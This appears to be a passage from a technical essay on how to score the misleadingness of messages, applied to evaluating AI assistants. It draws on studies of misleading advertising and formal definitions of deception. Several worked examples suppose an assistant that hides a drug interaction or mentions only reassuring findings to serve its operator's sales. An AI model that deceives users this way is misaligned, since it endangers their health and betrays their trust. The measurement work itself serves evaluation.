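
In all these examples the truth is the target and the prior is only the comparison belief. Some measures use the prior as their only reference and have no target. One is deceptive regret, which Abdulhai and colleagues tested alongside belief misalignment in their 2025 study of dialogue. With *b*ᵗ as the listener's list of beliefs after the sender's *t*-th utterance, it is

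$$R_{\text{regret}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \|b^{\,t} - b^{\,t-1}\|_1$$

This comparison adds up every change of belief, toward or away from the truth, so a good teacher gets a high score for deception. Abdulhai and colleagues point this out themselves, with the example of the honest seller who corrected a buyer's beliefs about a garage and a basement. The buyer's recorded beliefs changed on two features after the first utterance, three after the second and one after the third. Deceptive regret is therefore 6/3, or 2, near the top of its usual range of 0 to 2.5 for that task.

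Only two of those six changes were corrections. In the other four, the buyer apparently stopped believing in the backyard and the quiet neighborhood, then believed in both again. The seller never denied either feature, so these changes may be errors in the language model's estimates of the buyer's beliefs. Such errors cancel in belief misalignment if later estimates reverse them, because only the first and last beliefs count. They still accumulate in deceptive regret, and a longer conversation allows more of them.

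*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure in a quite different form, comparing the reward a listener gets after a conversation with the reward from acting on the prior. The reward can be success at a task or the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. The paper defines a speaker as deceptive if the listener would have done better without the conversation, and altruistic if the listener would have done worse. This version distinguishes helping the listener from harming them, so good teaching counts as altruistic. But the printed formula subtracts the reward under the prior from the reward after the conversation, so it is positive when the listener gains. Anyone who implements it has to reverse the sign to match the definition in the text.

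Fifty people rated how deceptive a set of short interactions were, in three scenarios. In each scenario, regret based on beliefs matched the ratings better than regret based on task reward, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.34 for a house sale, 0.25 and 0.17 for nutrition advice, and 0.37 and 0.26 for small talk between colleagues. This gives some support for scoring beliefs instead of outcomes, although the 0.25 correlation for nutrition advice is weak.

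### Ten advertisements

*Identifying Misleading Advertising* (Russo, Metcalf and Stephens, 1981) provides a direct test of the prior as a comparison belief. The researchers chose ten magazine ads that each made or implied a false claim and prepared a corrected version of each, changing only the misleading part. For every ad, some participants saw the original, some saw the correction and some saw neither, and all answered the same questions. Each participant saw a mixture of originals and corrections for different products. The researchers recruited 99 people through parents', church and women's organizations in the Chicago area and dropped 17 who had trouble reading several of the ads.

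The study counted only false beliefs that would help the advertiser. An ad for Dole bananas listed a banana at 85 calories, when a typical one has 101. People who guessed below 100 counted as misled, but people who guessed too high did not, because Dole had its own incentive to correct them.

The researchers called an ad "incrementally misleading" if significantly more people held the false belief after seeing it than without seeing it. They called an ad "exploitively misleading" if it didn't increase the false belief but significantly more people held that belief after seeing the original ad than after seeing the corrected version.

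| Product | No ad | Original ad | Corrected ad | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dole bananas | 44% | 92% | 20% | Incrementally misleading |
| Chevrolet Nova | 0% | 65% | 16% | Incrementally misleading |
| Carlton cigarettes | 94% | 92% | 40% | Exploitively misleading |
| Diet Imperial margarine | 85% | 100% | 24% | Exploitively misleading |
| Granola Bar | 87% | 82% | 56% | Exploitively misleading |
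| Tang breakfast drink | 39% | 40% | 12% | Exploitively misleading |
| Cheerios | 60% | 68% | 69% | Neither |
| Kellogg's cereal | 60% | 88% | 92% | Neither |
| Fleischmann's margarine | 88% | 94% | 95% | Neither |
| Mudd acne treatment | 61% | 82% | 74% | Neither |

The Granola Bar results show why a measure needs a comparison belief. The ad called the bars "wholesome", and 82% of its readers greatly overestimated how nutritious they were. But so did 87% of the people who had not seen the ad, so it would be wrong to blame the ad for creating the belief.

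Comparison with the prior belief works well for the Dole and Chevrolet ads. Half of the people who saw the original banana ad answered exactly 85 calories, compared with one in 36 of those who saw no ad. The Chevrolet ad showed a car with optional extras above the price of the basic car. Nobody in the group without the ad made that mistake about the price.

The Carlton ad is harder to judge from the prior. It truthfully said that Carlton was lowest in tar, next to a list of rival brands with 5 to 12 milligrams. The list left out several brands with less tar, including one with 1 milligram. Nearly everyone who saw the ad believed that the second-lowest brand had more than 1 milligram, but so did nearly everyone who hadn't seen it. The ad therefore had no effect when measured from the prior. When the researchers replaced the listed brands with the rivals that were really lowest, the share of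 people with the false belief fell to 40%.

The evidence is weaker for two of the four exploitive ads, Granola Bar and Tang. Recalculating the tests from the published percentages gives two-sided *p*-values of about 0.10 for the Granola Bar and 0.05 for Tang, although Russo and colleagues report both as below 0.05. The Granola Bar correction only removed the word "wholesome", yet its readers were wrong less often than people who had seen no ad, which may be chance. The differences for Carlton and Diet Imperial are much too large to be chance.

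The results also don't rule out that the last four ads were misleading. Each percentage comes from between 15 and 46 people. With 20 people per group, a rise from 50% would have to reach about 89% for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The increase for Kellogg's, from 60% to 88%, could easily be real. The researchers also had evidence that their corrections for Cheerios and Kellogg's didn't work, and they generally couldn't tell a poor correction from an ad that exploited nothing.

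### False beliefs that a message preserves

The main weakness of using the prior as the comparison belief is that a sender can preserve a false belief, and even exploit it, with a message that scores zero. Suppose two drugs interact, but a user gives this a probability of only 0.10 and asks an assistant when to take them. The assistant knows about the interaction and replies with a convenient schedule. The user stays at 0.10, so the score is log2(0.10/0.10), or zero. A different target would not help, because a message that leaves the belief unchanged scores zero against any target.

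It is reasonable not to hold the assistant responsible for a mistake it didn't cause if it had no way of knowing what the user believed, or if the subject never came up. This defense is much less convincing when the user's question relies on the false belief and the reply makes sense only if that belief is true. Russo and colleagues make a similar point about advertisers, who find it cheaper to link a product to what people already believe than to change their minds.

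Two of the conversations published by Abdulhai and colleagues show how this affects tests of AI systems. In the charity conversation, the donor wrongly believed from the start that the charity had a team of staff and volunteers and had already helped 100 children. The worker's silence on both points therefore adds nothing to the score.

In the other conversation, a customer asks a support agent about a laptop and suspects from a vague answer that it has a touchscreen. The agent replies that it has "a streamlined interface that supports a fluid workflow". The customer ends up wrong about three of the laptop's five features, and Abdulhai and colleagues report a belief misalignment of 0.6. That is three errors divided by five features, with nothing subtracted for what the customer believed before. But their formula gives a raw score of at most 3/7, or 0.43, for three final errors after seven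 replies. If the customer had assumed from the start that the laptop had all five features, the score would be zero, even though the agent's evasions would be just as bad.

A tester can partly deal with this by reporting both the score and the distance between the receiver's final belief and the target. A score near zero with a large final distance means the receiver was wrong before the message and is still wrong. This flags conversations worth reading, but it doesn't establish whether the sender should have corrected the mistake, which depends on what else the sender could have said.

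### Measuring the prior

Asking people for their prior can change it. Russo and colleagues give the example of a lottery ad that dwells on how to spend a million dollars. If researchers ask viewers about their chances of winning, most will correctly say the chances are small, but the question has made them consider odds they would otherwise have ignored.

A question can create an apparent effect in the same way. Suppose a user who has never worried about a drug interaction would give it a probability of 0.10. The question "How likely is it that these drugs interact?" sounds like a warning, so the user says 0.40. The assistant's reply then reassures the user, who returns to 0.10. If the drugs do interact, the reply scores +2 bits, even though the user's belief would not have changed without the question. Testers can make the question less suggestive by mixing it with questions about other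 drug pairs, some of which are safe, and about dosage and side effects.

The safer method is to use a control group, as in the advertising study. Testers randomly divide people into two groups, show the message to one and ask both the same questions afterward. Because the score is one distance minus another, testers can estimate the average score by subtracting the control group's average distance from that of the group shown the message, without asking anyone twice. They should average the distances, not the probabilities. If half of the control group gives the true answer a probability of 0.10 and the other half gives it 0.90, their average distance from the truth is 1.74 bits, but their average probability, 0.50, is only 1 bit from the truth.

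A control group cannot show which individuals the message misled. If the message helps half of its readers and harms the rest by the same amount, the average score is zero. Testers who care about a vulnerable minority, such as users who already hold a dangerous belief, need either a control group for that minority or to accept the risk of asking readers for their priors.

### Conversations with several turns

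In a long conversation, the tester can measure each reply against the receiver's belief just before it, or measure the whole conversation against the receiver's belief at the start. If the target is fixed, the results for the individual replies add up to the result for the whole conversation, so the choice matters only when someone judges or rewards individual replies.

Suppose an assistant's first reply lowers a user's probability of a real interaction from 0.40 to 0.10, and its second raises it to 0.30. The replies score +2 and −1.58 bits, and the conversation scores +0.42. The second reply looks excellent on its own, although it repairs only part of the damage from the first. A developer who trained on the lowest-scoring replies could end up rewarding an assistant for creating mistakes and then correcting them. Resetting the prior before each reply also hides persistent errors. If the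 assistant had left the user at 0.10 for ten more replies, each would have scored zero.

Scores for single replies help find where a conversation went wrong. When scores are used to judge or train the assistant, the prior should be what the receiver believed before the assistant's first reply.

### Priors that came from the same AI

Even the user's belief at the start of a conversation may come from the assistant. Suppose it wrongly reassured a user last month, lowering their probability of an interaction from 0.40 to 0.10. If it repeats the mistake today, the score is zero. If it brings the user back to 0.40, the score is −2 bits, and the assistant gets credit for undoing its error. The more people rely on one system, the more their priors will reflect its past mistakes, and the less misleading it will seem when it repeats them.

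A control group doesn't solve this if its members have used the assistant too. The advertising study may have had the same problem. Its ads came from popular magazines of 1975 to 1978, so some participants in the group not shown the Carlton ad may already have seen it or other ads from the same campaign. That group's 94% might then partly reflect earlier Carlton ads.

Testers can ask participants whether they have discussed the subject with the assistant before, but people forget, and they also hear its claims from others. Using invented products and events avoids this problem because the assistant can't have already influenced anyone's beliefs about them, but it also excludes the real misconceptions that a message might exploit. For real topics, the best approach is probably to record people's beliefs before they start using an assistant, give access to a randomly chosen group, and compare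 that group with the rest after several months.

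## Comparing with what a candid answer would have produced

A reply that keeps a false belief in place scores zero if we measure from the user's prior. Suppose two drugs interact and the assistant knows it. A user thinks the probability of an interaction is only 0.10 and asks whether there is anything to worry about. The assistant replies that most people take both drugs without trouble, and the user stays at 0.10. A candid answer, stating what the assistant believes, how sure it is and why, would have raised the user's probability to 0.70. With the truth as the target, the reply scores zero measured from the prior, but log2(0.70/0.10), or 2.81 bits, measured from the candid answer.

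Russo and colleagues made a comparison of this kind when they tested advertisements against corrected versions. Sobel turned the idea into a general definition.

### Sobel's definition

Sobel first rejects two simpler definitions. If a message were deceptive only when it left the receiver certain of something false, hardly any message would qualify, because few receivers rule out the truth completely. If it were deceptive whenever it left the receiver less than certain of the truth, nearly every message would qualify. He therefore compares the message *m* with another message *n* that the sender could have sent. Message *m* is deceptive if, for some such *n*,

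$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho$$

Here μ(· | *m*) is the receiver's belief after *m*, *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives the true answer no probability. The message *n* must leave the true answer some probability. In words, the receiver's actual belief is a mixture of the belief that *n* would have produced and the wholly wrong belief ρ.

For the soothing reply, the wholly wrong belief is certainty that the drugs are safe together. Here *p* is one seventh, because one seventh of 0.70 is 0.10. Whenever the definition applies, the probability of the true answer is *p* times what it would have been after *n*. The misleadingness score against the truth, with *n* as the comparison, is therefore −log2 *p*, which is again 2.81 bits for the soothing reply.

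A message can have a positive score without being deceptive under Sobel's definition. He proves that a message is deceptive relative to *n* only if no other answer loses a larger share of its probability than the true one does. Suppose a new drug has given a patient a rash, and a candid answer would lead the patient to put 0.50 on the drug, 0.40 on food and 0.10 on soap. A reply that leaves the patient with 0.40 on the drug, 0.20 on food and 0.40 on soap scores +0.32 bits. It isn't deceptive relative to the candid answer, because food loses half its probability and the drug loses only a fifth.

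Sobel calls a message "strongly deceptive" if the alternative would have raised the receiver's probability for the true answer and shrunk all the others by the same factor. Every deceptive message meets this condition when there are only two possible answers, but few do when there are three or more. Suppose a candid answer would have left the patient with probabilities of 0.60 for the true answer, 0.30 for food and 0.10 for soap. A reply that leaves 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 is strongly deceptive, since food stays three times as likely as soap. A reply that leaves 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05 is deceptive but not strongly so, because it also changes the odds between the two wrong answers.

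Sobel shows that a strongly deceptive message hurts any receiver who acts sensibly on their beliefs, whatever their goals, provided it changes what they do. For ordinary deception, the guarantee of harm is weaker and covers only receivers who gain from the one right action and get nothing from any other. Suppose the patient is only deciding whether to buy an expensive new soap, and would buy it at a probability of 0.10 but not at 0.05. The reply that leaves the probability of soap at 0.05 is deceptive, but it saves them money. Sobel acknowledges that his broader definition may allow "too much" deception.

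### The prior, silence and closed minds

For Sobel, the prior matters only if the sender could have left the receiver with that belief, for example by saying nothing. If silence leaves the prior unchanged, a message that moves the receiver further from the truth is deceptive, but silence is also deceptive if the sender could have moved the receiver closer to the truth.

Silence often changes beliefs. A user who asks directly about interactions and gets only a dosing schedule may take the omission as evidence that there are none, and lower their probability of an interaction from 0.10 to 0.05. The omission then scores 1 bit measured from the prior and 3.81 bits measured from the belief a candid answer would have produced.

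The same approach works for signals that receivers have learned to discount. Even if a firefly's mimicry is "priced in", as the forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* puts it, it is still deceptive if the mimic could have sent another signal that would have left its prey better informed.

Sobel sees two faults in measuring from the prior. A message can count as deceptive even when its content made no difference, and a sender may have no way to avoid deceiving. Suppose a user distrusts AI systems so deeply that any reply about drugs lowers their probability of a real interaction from 0.40 to 0.20. Every reply then scores +1 bit when measured from the prior, but zero when compared with another reply. In Sobel's model, nobody can deceive a receiver whose belief is the same after every message, and a sender with a finite set of messages always has one that isn't deceptive.

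This comparison is fair to a sender whose audience would not have believed a candid answer, but a sender can also cause that distrust. An assistant that has lied so often that nobody listens to it will score zero from then on. Testers can detect this by measuring how far candid answers shift its users' beliefs, and comparing that with the shift when the same answers come from a more trusted source.

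### Senders who don't know the answer

The sender in Sobel's basic model knows the truth. When the sender and receiver disagree about the facts, Sobel recommends applying his definitions from the sender's point of view, and he notes that a sender may then intend to deceive without succeeding. A tester can do this by using the sender's posterior as the target. If the assistant in the drug example gives an interaction a probability of 0.90, the soothing reply scores 2.37 bits instead of 2.81.

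An uncertain sender may also lack the words to say exactly what they believe. Sobel describes a sender who thinks the first of two answers is highly likely but can say only "it's the first", "it's the second" or "it's one of the two". Both parties may be better off if the sender claims to know that it's the first. Adding phrases such as "much more likely" removes the need to exaggerate. Sobel isn't sure that reporting a wrong probability is lying, though he is inclined to say so of a forecaster who has grounds for a 95% chance of rain and reports 5%. He points out that an observer may be unable to prove it. A score based on beliefs doesn't require deciding whether the forecaster lied, since it depends only on the effects of saying 5% and of saying 95%.

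### Constructing the candid answer

Testers can't observe what a user would have believed after a candid answer the user never received, so they have to write that answer and show it to comparable people. They should change only what makes the actual reply less than candid, so that any difference in belief comes from the difference in candor.

The candid answer should respond to the same question as the message being tested, at the same point in the conversation and at about the same length. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* reports that an answer's level of detail and the confidence of its wording both influence what people believe and how strongly. If testers compared a two-line reply with a page of careful explanation, they would partly be measuring the effect of a longer text.

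A candid answer should also state a probability, or words that users take to mean one, along with the main reasons for it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one that the system itself considers most probable. Like MASK's standard, this lets an assistant sound certain when it is barely convinced, so it is too coarse for a comparison belief.

Asking the assistant to be honest may not produce a candid answer, because a truthful reply can still leave out the assistant's doubts or reasons. Testers do better to elicit the assistant's belief and its reasons separately, write the candid answer from them, and check that it contains both.

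The comparison belief must reflect how far users actually trust the assistant. Abdulhai and colleagues' formal model of a conversation assumes a naive listener who treats every claim as true with the same high probability. A user who starts with a 0.10 probability that the drugs interact, and thinks the assistant is right 95% of the time, should move to 0.68 on being told that they do. A user who also starts at 0.10 but thinks the assistant is right 80% of the time should move only to 0.31. A reassuring reply that leaves both users at 0.10 scores 2.76 bits for the first and 1.62 for the second when measured against these updated beliefs.

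A tester who assumed perfect trust would blame the assistant for the user's skepticism. If the assistant's belief is 0.90 but a candid answer would have moved a wary user only from 0.10 to 0.15, the soothing reply deprived that user of 0.58 bits of accuracy. A tester who assumed the user would adopt the 0.90 would report a loss of 3.17 bits.

The most direct test randomly assigns users to read either the actual reply or the candid answer, then asks both groups for their probabilities. A third group that reads neither lets testers measure the change from the prior as well. Testers should try several versions of the candid answer, since their effects will differ slightly. If three versions bring users to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the soothing reply scores 2.58, 2.81 and 3.00 bits, so it counts as misleading under all three. A reply that leaves users at 0.65 scores −0.12, +0.11 and +0.30 bits, so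 the test can't establish whether it misled them, because the sign depends on which version is used.

Long conversations are harder to judge because a candid answer to the user's first question would have changed the second question. Testers can replace a single reply with a candid one and immediately ask what the user believes. For a whole conversation, they need people to answer candidly throughout, based on the assistant's beliefs.

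### Best, typical and complete answers

Sobel's definition allows a comparison with any message the sender could have sent, but testers have to choose one to build a measure. They could use a candid answer of similar length, the message that would have brought the user closest to the target, the answer that honest assistants typically give, or a full disclosure of everything the assistant knows.

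The table shows the effect of this choice when the drugs interact and the truth is the target. The soothing reply leaves the user's belief at 0.10. A partial reply, which mentions that some patients have felt dizzy, raises it to 0.40.

| Comparison | User's belief after it | Score of soothing reply | Score of partial reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.10 | 0 | −2.00 |
| Full disclosure, read in a hurry | 0.30 | +1.58 | −0.42 |
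| Typical honest answer | 0.55 | +2.46 | +0.46 |
| Candid answer | 0.70 | +2.81 | +0.81 |
| Best available message | 0.95 | +3.25 | +1.25 |

The partial reply always scores 2 bits lower than the soothing one, but whether it counts as misleading depends on the comparison.

Using the best available message as the benchmark makes sense when the sender knows the truth, as in Sobel's model, but not when the sender is uncertain. The message that raises this user's belief to 0.95 might be "these drugs definitely interact", which claims more than the assistant knows. Compared with that exaggeration, the candid answer scores +0.44 bits. A developer who trained on this comparison would penalize the assistant for admitting doubt whenever its best guess turned out to be right. Using the sender's posterior as the target removes most of the problem, because an exaggeration that pushes the user past the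 sender's belief no longer counts as an improvement.

A typical honest answer is easier to obtain. Testers can collect replies from pharmacists or from several other assistants and measure their average effect. But this only compares the assistant with common practice, so if all the collected replies leave out the same risk, an assistant that also omits it will score zero for that omission.

Full disclosure can be one of the most lenient standards, even though it sounds like the strictest. Forty pages of trial reports may leave a hurried user with a credence of 0.30 and a pharmacist with one of 0.90, so the same reply would count as informative for one and misleading for the other. A candid answer of ordinary length is the best default because it holds the assistant to what it could reasonably have told this user.

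### Incomplete answers

Even this default counts the partial reply as misleading, although it raised the user's probability from 0.10 to 0.40. This follows from Sobel's definition. In a game where the sender can withhold information but can't make false claims, he classifies partial disclosure as deceptive whenever full disclosure is possible. He mentions this as the one economically relevant situation where using the prior as the benchmark would change the verdict. Since every short answer leaves something out, a critic could fairly say that the measure counts ordinary conversation as misleading.

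Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, goes further and objects to judging single messages. He treats the sender and receiver as joint managers of a communication channel with limited capacity. If three states are equally likely, the channel must carry 1.58 bits for the receiver to always identify the right one. If it carries only one bit, the sender has two words to choose from, so one word has to cover two states. A receiver who hears that word can't get beyond a probability of 0.50 for either state, even if both parties want the same thing. With full disclosure as the benchmark, the word scores 1 bit, although the sender had nothing better to send. Limiting the candid answer to the length of the actual reply avoids this mistake.

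Martínez's main example doesn't depend on a shortage of words. He returns to Skyrms's game, retold earlier as a story about mating. Terrestrial and amphibious females prefer the beach, while males prefer dry land with terrestrial females and water with amphibious ones. He describes a compromise that gives each side an average payoff exactly halfway between what it would get under its own favorite arrangement and under the other side's. Terrestrial females send "beach" 70% of the time and "dry land" otherwise. Amphibious females send "beach" 30% of the time and "water" otherwise, and aquatic females always send "water". A male who receives "beach" assigns a probability of 0.70 to the female being terrestrial and 0.30 to her being amphibious.

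When an amphibious female sends "beach", the probability the male assigns to her true type falls from 0.33 to 0.30. Her signal is therefore misleading under both Skyrms's definition and Fallis and Lewis's, with a score of 0.15 bits. Martínez finds it awkward to call this manipulation when the arrangement benefits both sides equally.

He is criticizing definitions that start from the prior, but Sobel's definition has the same problem with a different female, a terrestrial one who sends "beach". Her signal raises the male's probability for her true type from 0.33 to 0.70. The "dry land" signal would have raised it to 1, so "beach" is deceptive by Sobel's definition and scores 0.51 bits.

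A forum post, *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, accepts Martínez's point that senders and receivers have different interests but defends calling a single signal deceptive. It gives the example of a health agency that advises the public against buying face masks because it wants to save them for doctors. The advice may be good policy, but it is designed to control what people do instead of informing them. Suppose masks work, and the advice leads people to assign that a probability of 0.30, when a candid answer would have led them to assign 0.80. The advice scores 1.42 bits, however well it distributes the masks. One commenter added that the agency would lose credibility for its next announcement, an effect that a score for a single message leaves out.

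Martínez is right that a compromise can be fair and still leave someone misinformed, which is a good reason not to treat every positive score as wrongdoing. The argument is weaker as a defense of an AI assistant whose users have never agreed to a compromise and don't know that one exists.

### Withholding and deceiving

Many people would say that an assistant that gives a partial answer withholds information without deceiving anyone, but philosophers disagree about where to draw this line, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On one view, keeping someone ignorant of the capital of Estonia leaves them "in the dark" but doesn't deceive them, because they haven't come to believe something false, such as that the capital is Riga. Chisholm and Feehan use a broader definition of deception, which includes hiding a newspaper so that someone won't learn of an earthquake, and even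 merely allowing a false belief to continue.

The score from a candid answer doesn't separate these cases. If a user starts at 0.50, hears nothing useful and stays there when a candid answer would have brought them to 0.90, the score is 0.85 bits, even though the user is no more mistaken than before. *From Hallucination to Scheming* lists omission alongside fabrication as a mechanism of deception, but defines it as a failure to provide *relevant* true information. The US Federal Trade Commission also accepts that omissions can deceive. Sobel explains that the practice must be one that would mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and it must matter to what the consumer does. Testers can apply the second requirement by leaving out of the candid answer any fact that has no bearing on the user's decision.

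Reporting two scores, one measured from the user's prior and one from the belief a candid answer would have produced, distinguishes most cases. If the first is negative and the second is positive, the reply informed the user, but less than it could have, so "withheld information" describes it better than "misled". If both are positive, the reply made the user's belief worse.

The soothing reply, at zero and 2.81 bits, falls between these. Chisholm and Feehan suggest asking whether the user would have lost the false belief without the reply. Suppose users who get no reply usually call a pharmacist and reach 0.60. Then the reply stops a user who gets it from finding out, and it scores 2.58 bits against what that user would otherwise have believed. Testers will miss this if they assume that users who get no reply keep the prior, or if they measure those users' beliefs before anyone has had time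 to call.

### Confidential and dangerous information

Sometimes the assistant shouldn't give the candid answer. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant whether layoffs are planned. They are, but the plans are confidential. The employee initially thinks the probability that layoffs are planned is 0.30. A candid answer would raise it to 0.95, while "I can't discuss staffing plans" would leave it at 0.30. Compared with the candid answer, the refusal scores 1.66 bits, so the measure would count keeping a legitimate secret as misleading.

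The solution is to compare with the most candid answer the assistant is permitted to give. The refusal then scores zero, while a false "no layoffs are planned" that lowers the employee's probability of layoffs to 0.10 scores 1.58 bits. Similarly, an assistant asked how to make a poison may decline, but claiming that the substance is harmless still counts as misleading.

A refusal protects a secret only if the assistant refuses whether or not there is something to hide. If it discusses staffing freely when no layoffs are planned and refuses only before layoffs, employees will learn to treat a refusal as a sign of layoffs. A refusal might then raise the probability they assign to layoffs to 0.80.

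Testers need to decide what is confidential before they see any scores. Otherwise a seller could declare a product's defects confidential and make every evasion look candid. Kind motives don't justify an exception. Sobel's definition covers a doctor who hides the details of a terminal diagnosis to spare the patient. A tester who thinks the doctor was right can say so separately.

### Honest mistakes

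When the actual reply is the candid answer, the receiver's belief and the comparison belief are identical, so every term in the formula is the logarithm of 1 and the score is zero whichever target the tester uses. The assistant that consulted an outdated drug database and candidly passed on what it found scored +2 bits when measured from the prior, but it scores zero when measured from its own candid answer. The assistant that carelessly misread a good report also scores zero on this measure.

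Comparing a message with a candid answer is useful for finding out whether a system is holding back what it believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty, stating something the system believes to be false, from incompetence, stating something false that it believes. An operator who wants to know whether instructions to sell more consultations have made an assistant less candid should use a comparison that excludes errors caused by gaps in the assistant's knowledge, since those errors would obscure the effect of the instructions.

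Honesty training may also need to separate sincere errors from dishonesty. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained a model to state whether its previous answer was true, using difficult questions that the model got wrong in ten out of ten trials, usually with the same wrong answer. When the training statements matched the truth but contradicted the model's belief, the improvement in honesty that otherwise spread to new situations mostly disappeared. When they matched the belief but contradicted the truth, much of the improvement returned. The experiment didn't test a misleadingness score, but it suggests that penalizing sincere errors as dishonesty could weaken the training.

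Someone deciding whether patients should use the assistant needs to know how often patients end up believing something false, so a measure that scores honest mistakes as zero is wrong for that purpose. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* includes a theorem that sufficiently capable systems with enough knowledge of their environment are truthful whenever they are honest. Such a system would make no honest mistakes for the score to leave out, but a tester can't assume that an assistant meets those conditions in medicine.

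### The candid answer as the target

So far, the belief a candid answer would have produced has been only a point of comparison. A tester could instead make it the target and treat any departure from it as an error. Eilat and Neeman's model has a similar deception cost, which grows with the distance from the belief that the expected message would have produced.

The tester then can't use the prior as the comparison, because the soothing reply left the user's belief unchanged and would again score zero. Instead, the tester has to use the distance from the target with nothing subtracted. For the soothing reply, the distance from the target of 0.70 to the user's belief of 0.10 is 1.49 bits.

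Comparing with a candid answer doesn't require deciding what is true. Unlike the penalty in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, it also doesn't penalize the sender for ignorance that would remain after a candid answer. But a plain distance can't be negative, so a reply that raises the user's belief that the drugs interact from 0.10 to 0.90 scores 0.22 bits even if they do interact and the reply left the user better informed than the candid answer would have.

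The candid answer may also be badly worded. Suppose most users would read its "70%" as meaning that the drug is 70% safe, and end with a belief of 0.20. If that belief is the target, a clearer reply that brings them to 0.70 is 0.77 bits away and looks misleading. If the target is the truth and the candid answer is used only for comparison, the same reply scores −1.81 bits, which correctly indicates that it informed them.

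## Choosing a benchmark when the AI is uncertain or wrong

The five benchmarks mostly agree when an assistant knows the answer and gives it. They disagree when it is unsure, when it has misread its evidence, or when it hides a belief that happens to be false. Anyone who waits for such a case before picking a benchmark will be tempted to pick the one that gives the verdict they expected. It is safer to settle the measure beforehand, in this order:

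1. Say what the number is for: who will read it, and what they will do if it is high.
2. Choose the target.
3. Choose the comparison belief.
4. Work out how to estimate both, and how to measure the receiver's belief after the message.
5. Run the measure on invented cases where the right verdict is already clear.
6. Report the score together with the choices behind it.

The purpose comes first because one message can raise several questions. Bertomeu and Cheynel mention a parallel in US securities law. The regulator can penalize a company for a material misstatement without evidence that investors relied on it, but damages at trial typically depend on the losses it caused. A measure built for one of these questions would be poorly suited to the other.

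The tester chooses the target before the comparison belief because only the choice of target can change how two replies to the same user rank. A tester who finds at step four that they can't estimate their target should narrow the claim instead of switching targets without saying so. A team that wants to measure honesty but has only an answer key can still report how its assistant affected users' accuracy.

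Many teams will also want a language model to play the user at step four, but *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) shows that this takes care. The study measured what people learn from science news by subtracting the share of questions they answered correctly before reading from the share afterward. Thirty undergraduates answered six questions on each of 30 topics, and the researchers then built a simulated reader to do the same. A model that was just asked the questions was far too accurate and never chose "I do not know". The simulation came closer to human answers when the model worked from a short memory of the article instead of the text, and spread its probability over all the options. Even then, it answered more accurately than the students did before reading.

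A simulated user who knows more than real users can reverse the verdict on a reply. Suppose two drugs interact, and a reply raises the probability real users assign to an interaction from 0.40 to 0.50, which scores −0.32 bits. If the simulated user starts at 0.70 and also ends at 0.50, the same reply scores +0.49 bits because it moves that user away from the truth.

### Matching the pair to the purpose

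| Purpose | Target | Comparison belief | What to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | Truth | Belief of similar users who got no reply | The actual reply |
| Honesty of the system | Sender's posterior | Belief after a candid answer | The actual reply |
| Care with evidence | Full-information posterior | Prior | The candid answer |
| Training reward | Truth or full-information posterior | Any belief the system cannot influence | The actual reply |

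When measuring harm to users, the benchmark should be the truth, because people act on their beliefs whether or not the assistant could have known better. But a message can score high without doing harm. Sobel calls a message damaging only if another available message would have led the receiver to a better decision. An error about a drug the user will never take harms nobody, so testers should ask about things that affect what users do. For quantities such as doses, they may also want a score that penalizes near misses less. Sobel notes that one could call a belief split between the two values next to the true one closer to the truth than a belief split between values further away, a difference the logarithmic score ignores.

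For honesty, both the target and the comparison belief should come from what the assistant believes. Measuring from the user's prior would be too lenient. Suppose an assistant believes 0.80 and moves a user from 0.40 to 0.50 while hiding its main reason. A candid answer would have moved the user to 0.70. The reply scores −0.20 bits when measured from the prior, because it moved the user slightly toward the assistant's belief, but +0.24 bits when measured from the belief the candid answer would have produced.

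Testing how carefully an assistant handles evidence requires both a different benchmark and scoring the assistant's candid answer instead of its reply. A reply that conceals the assistant's conclusion also conceals any mistakes the assistant made in reading its sources.

### One case worked through

A user estimates a 0.40 probability that two drugs interact. The assistant puts the probability at 0.80 because it misread a study that supports only 0.20. The assistant's operator profits from sales of one of the drugs, so the assistant mentions only the reassuring findings, which lowers the user's estimate to 0.20. A candid reply would have raised the estimate to 0.70, short of the assistant's own 0.80 because the user doesn't completely trust the assistant.

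| Target | Selective reply, from the prior | Selective reply, from the candid answer | Candid reply, from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, if the drugs interact | +1.00 | +1.81 | −0.81 |
| Truth, if they do not | −0.42 | −1.42 | +1.00 |
| Sender's belief, 0.80 | +0.72 | +1.16 | −0.45 |
| Evidence, 0.20 | −0.13 | −0.77 | +0.64 |

The first two rows use only the user's probabilities. For example, if the drugs are safe together, the candid reply scores log2(0.60/0.30), or 1 bit, because it halves the user's probability for the right answer. Each of the last two rows is an average of the first two, weighted by the target's probabilities.

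Suppose the drugs are in fact safe together. The selective reply then scores −0.42 against the truth and +0.72 against the assistant's belief. The assistant tried to deceive the user by leading them away from what it believed. Because that belief was wrong, the attempted deception helped by leading the user toward the truth.

The candid reply has the opposite signs, +1.00 against the truth and −0.45 against the assistant's belief. The assistant made an honest error, openly sharing a mistaken view that left the user worse informed. The score of +0.64 against the evidence shows that the error was avoidable, since a correct reading of the study would have pointed the other way.

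If the drugs do interact, the selective reply misleads the user by +1.00 bit, as the assistant intended. The candid reply scores −0.81 and looks excellent, but only because the assistant's misreading happened to match the facts when the study did not. The evidence row stays at +0.64 in both cases, so it suits a tester who is checking for care.

That tester would make a mistake by scoring the selective reply. The reply brings the user to exactly the 0.20 that the study supports and scores −0.13, so the result would suggest that the assistant had handled the study well.

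The table also shows that for some targets, the user would have done better with no reply. Measured from the prior of 0.40, the selective reply misleads if the target is above about 0.29, and the candid reply misleads if it is below about 0.55. Between those values, both replies move the user further from the target.

### Separating lack of candor from honest error

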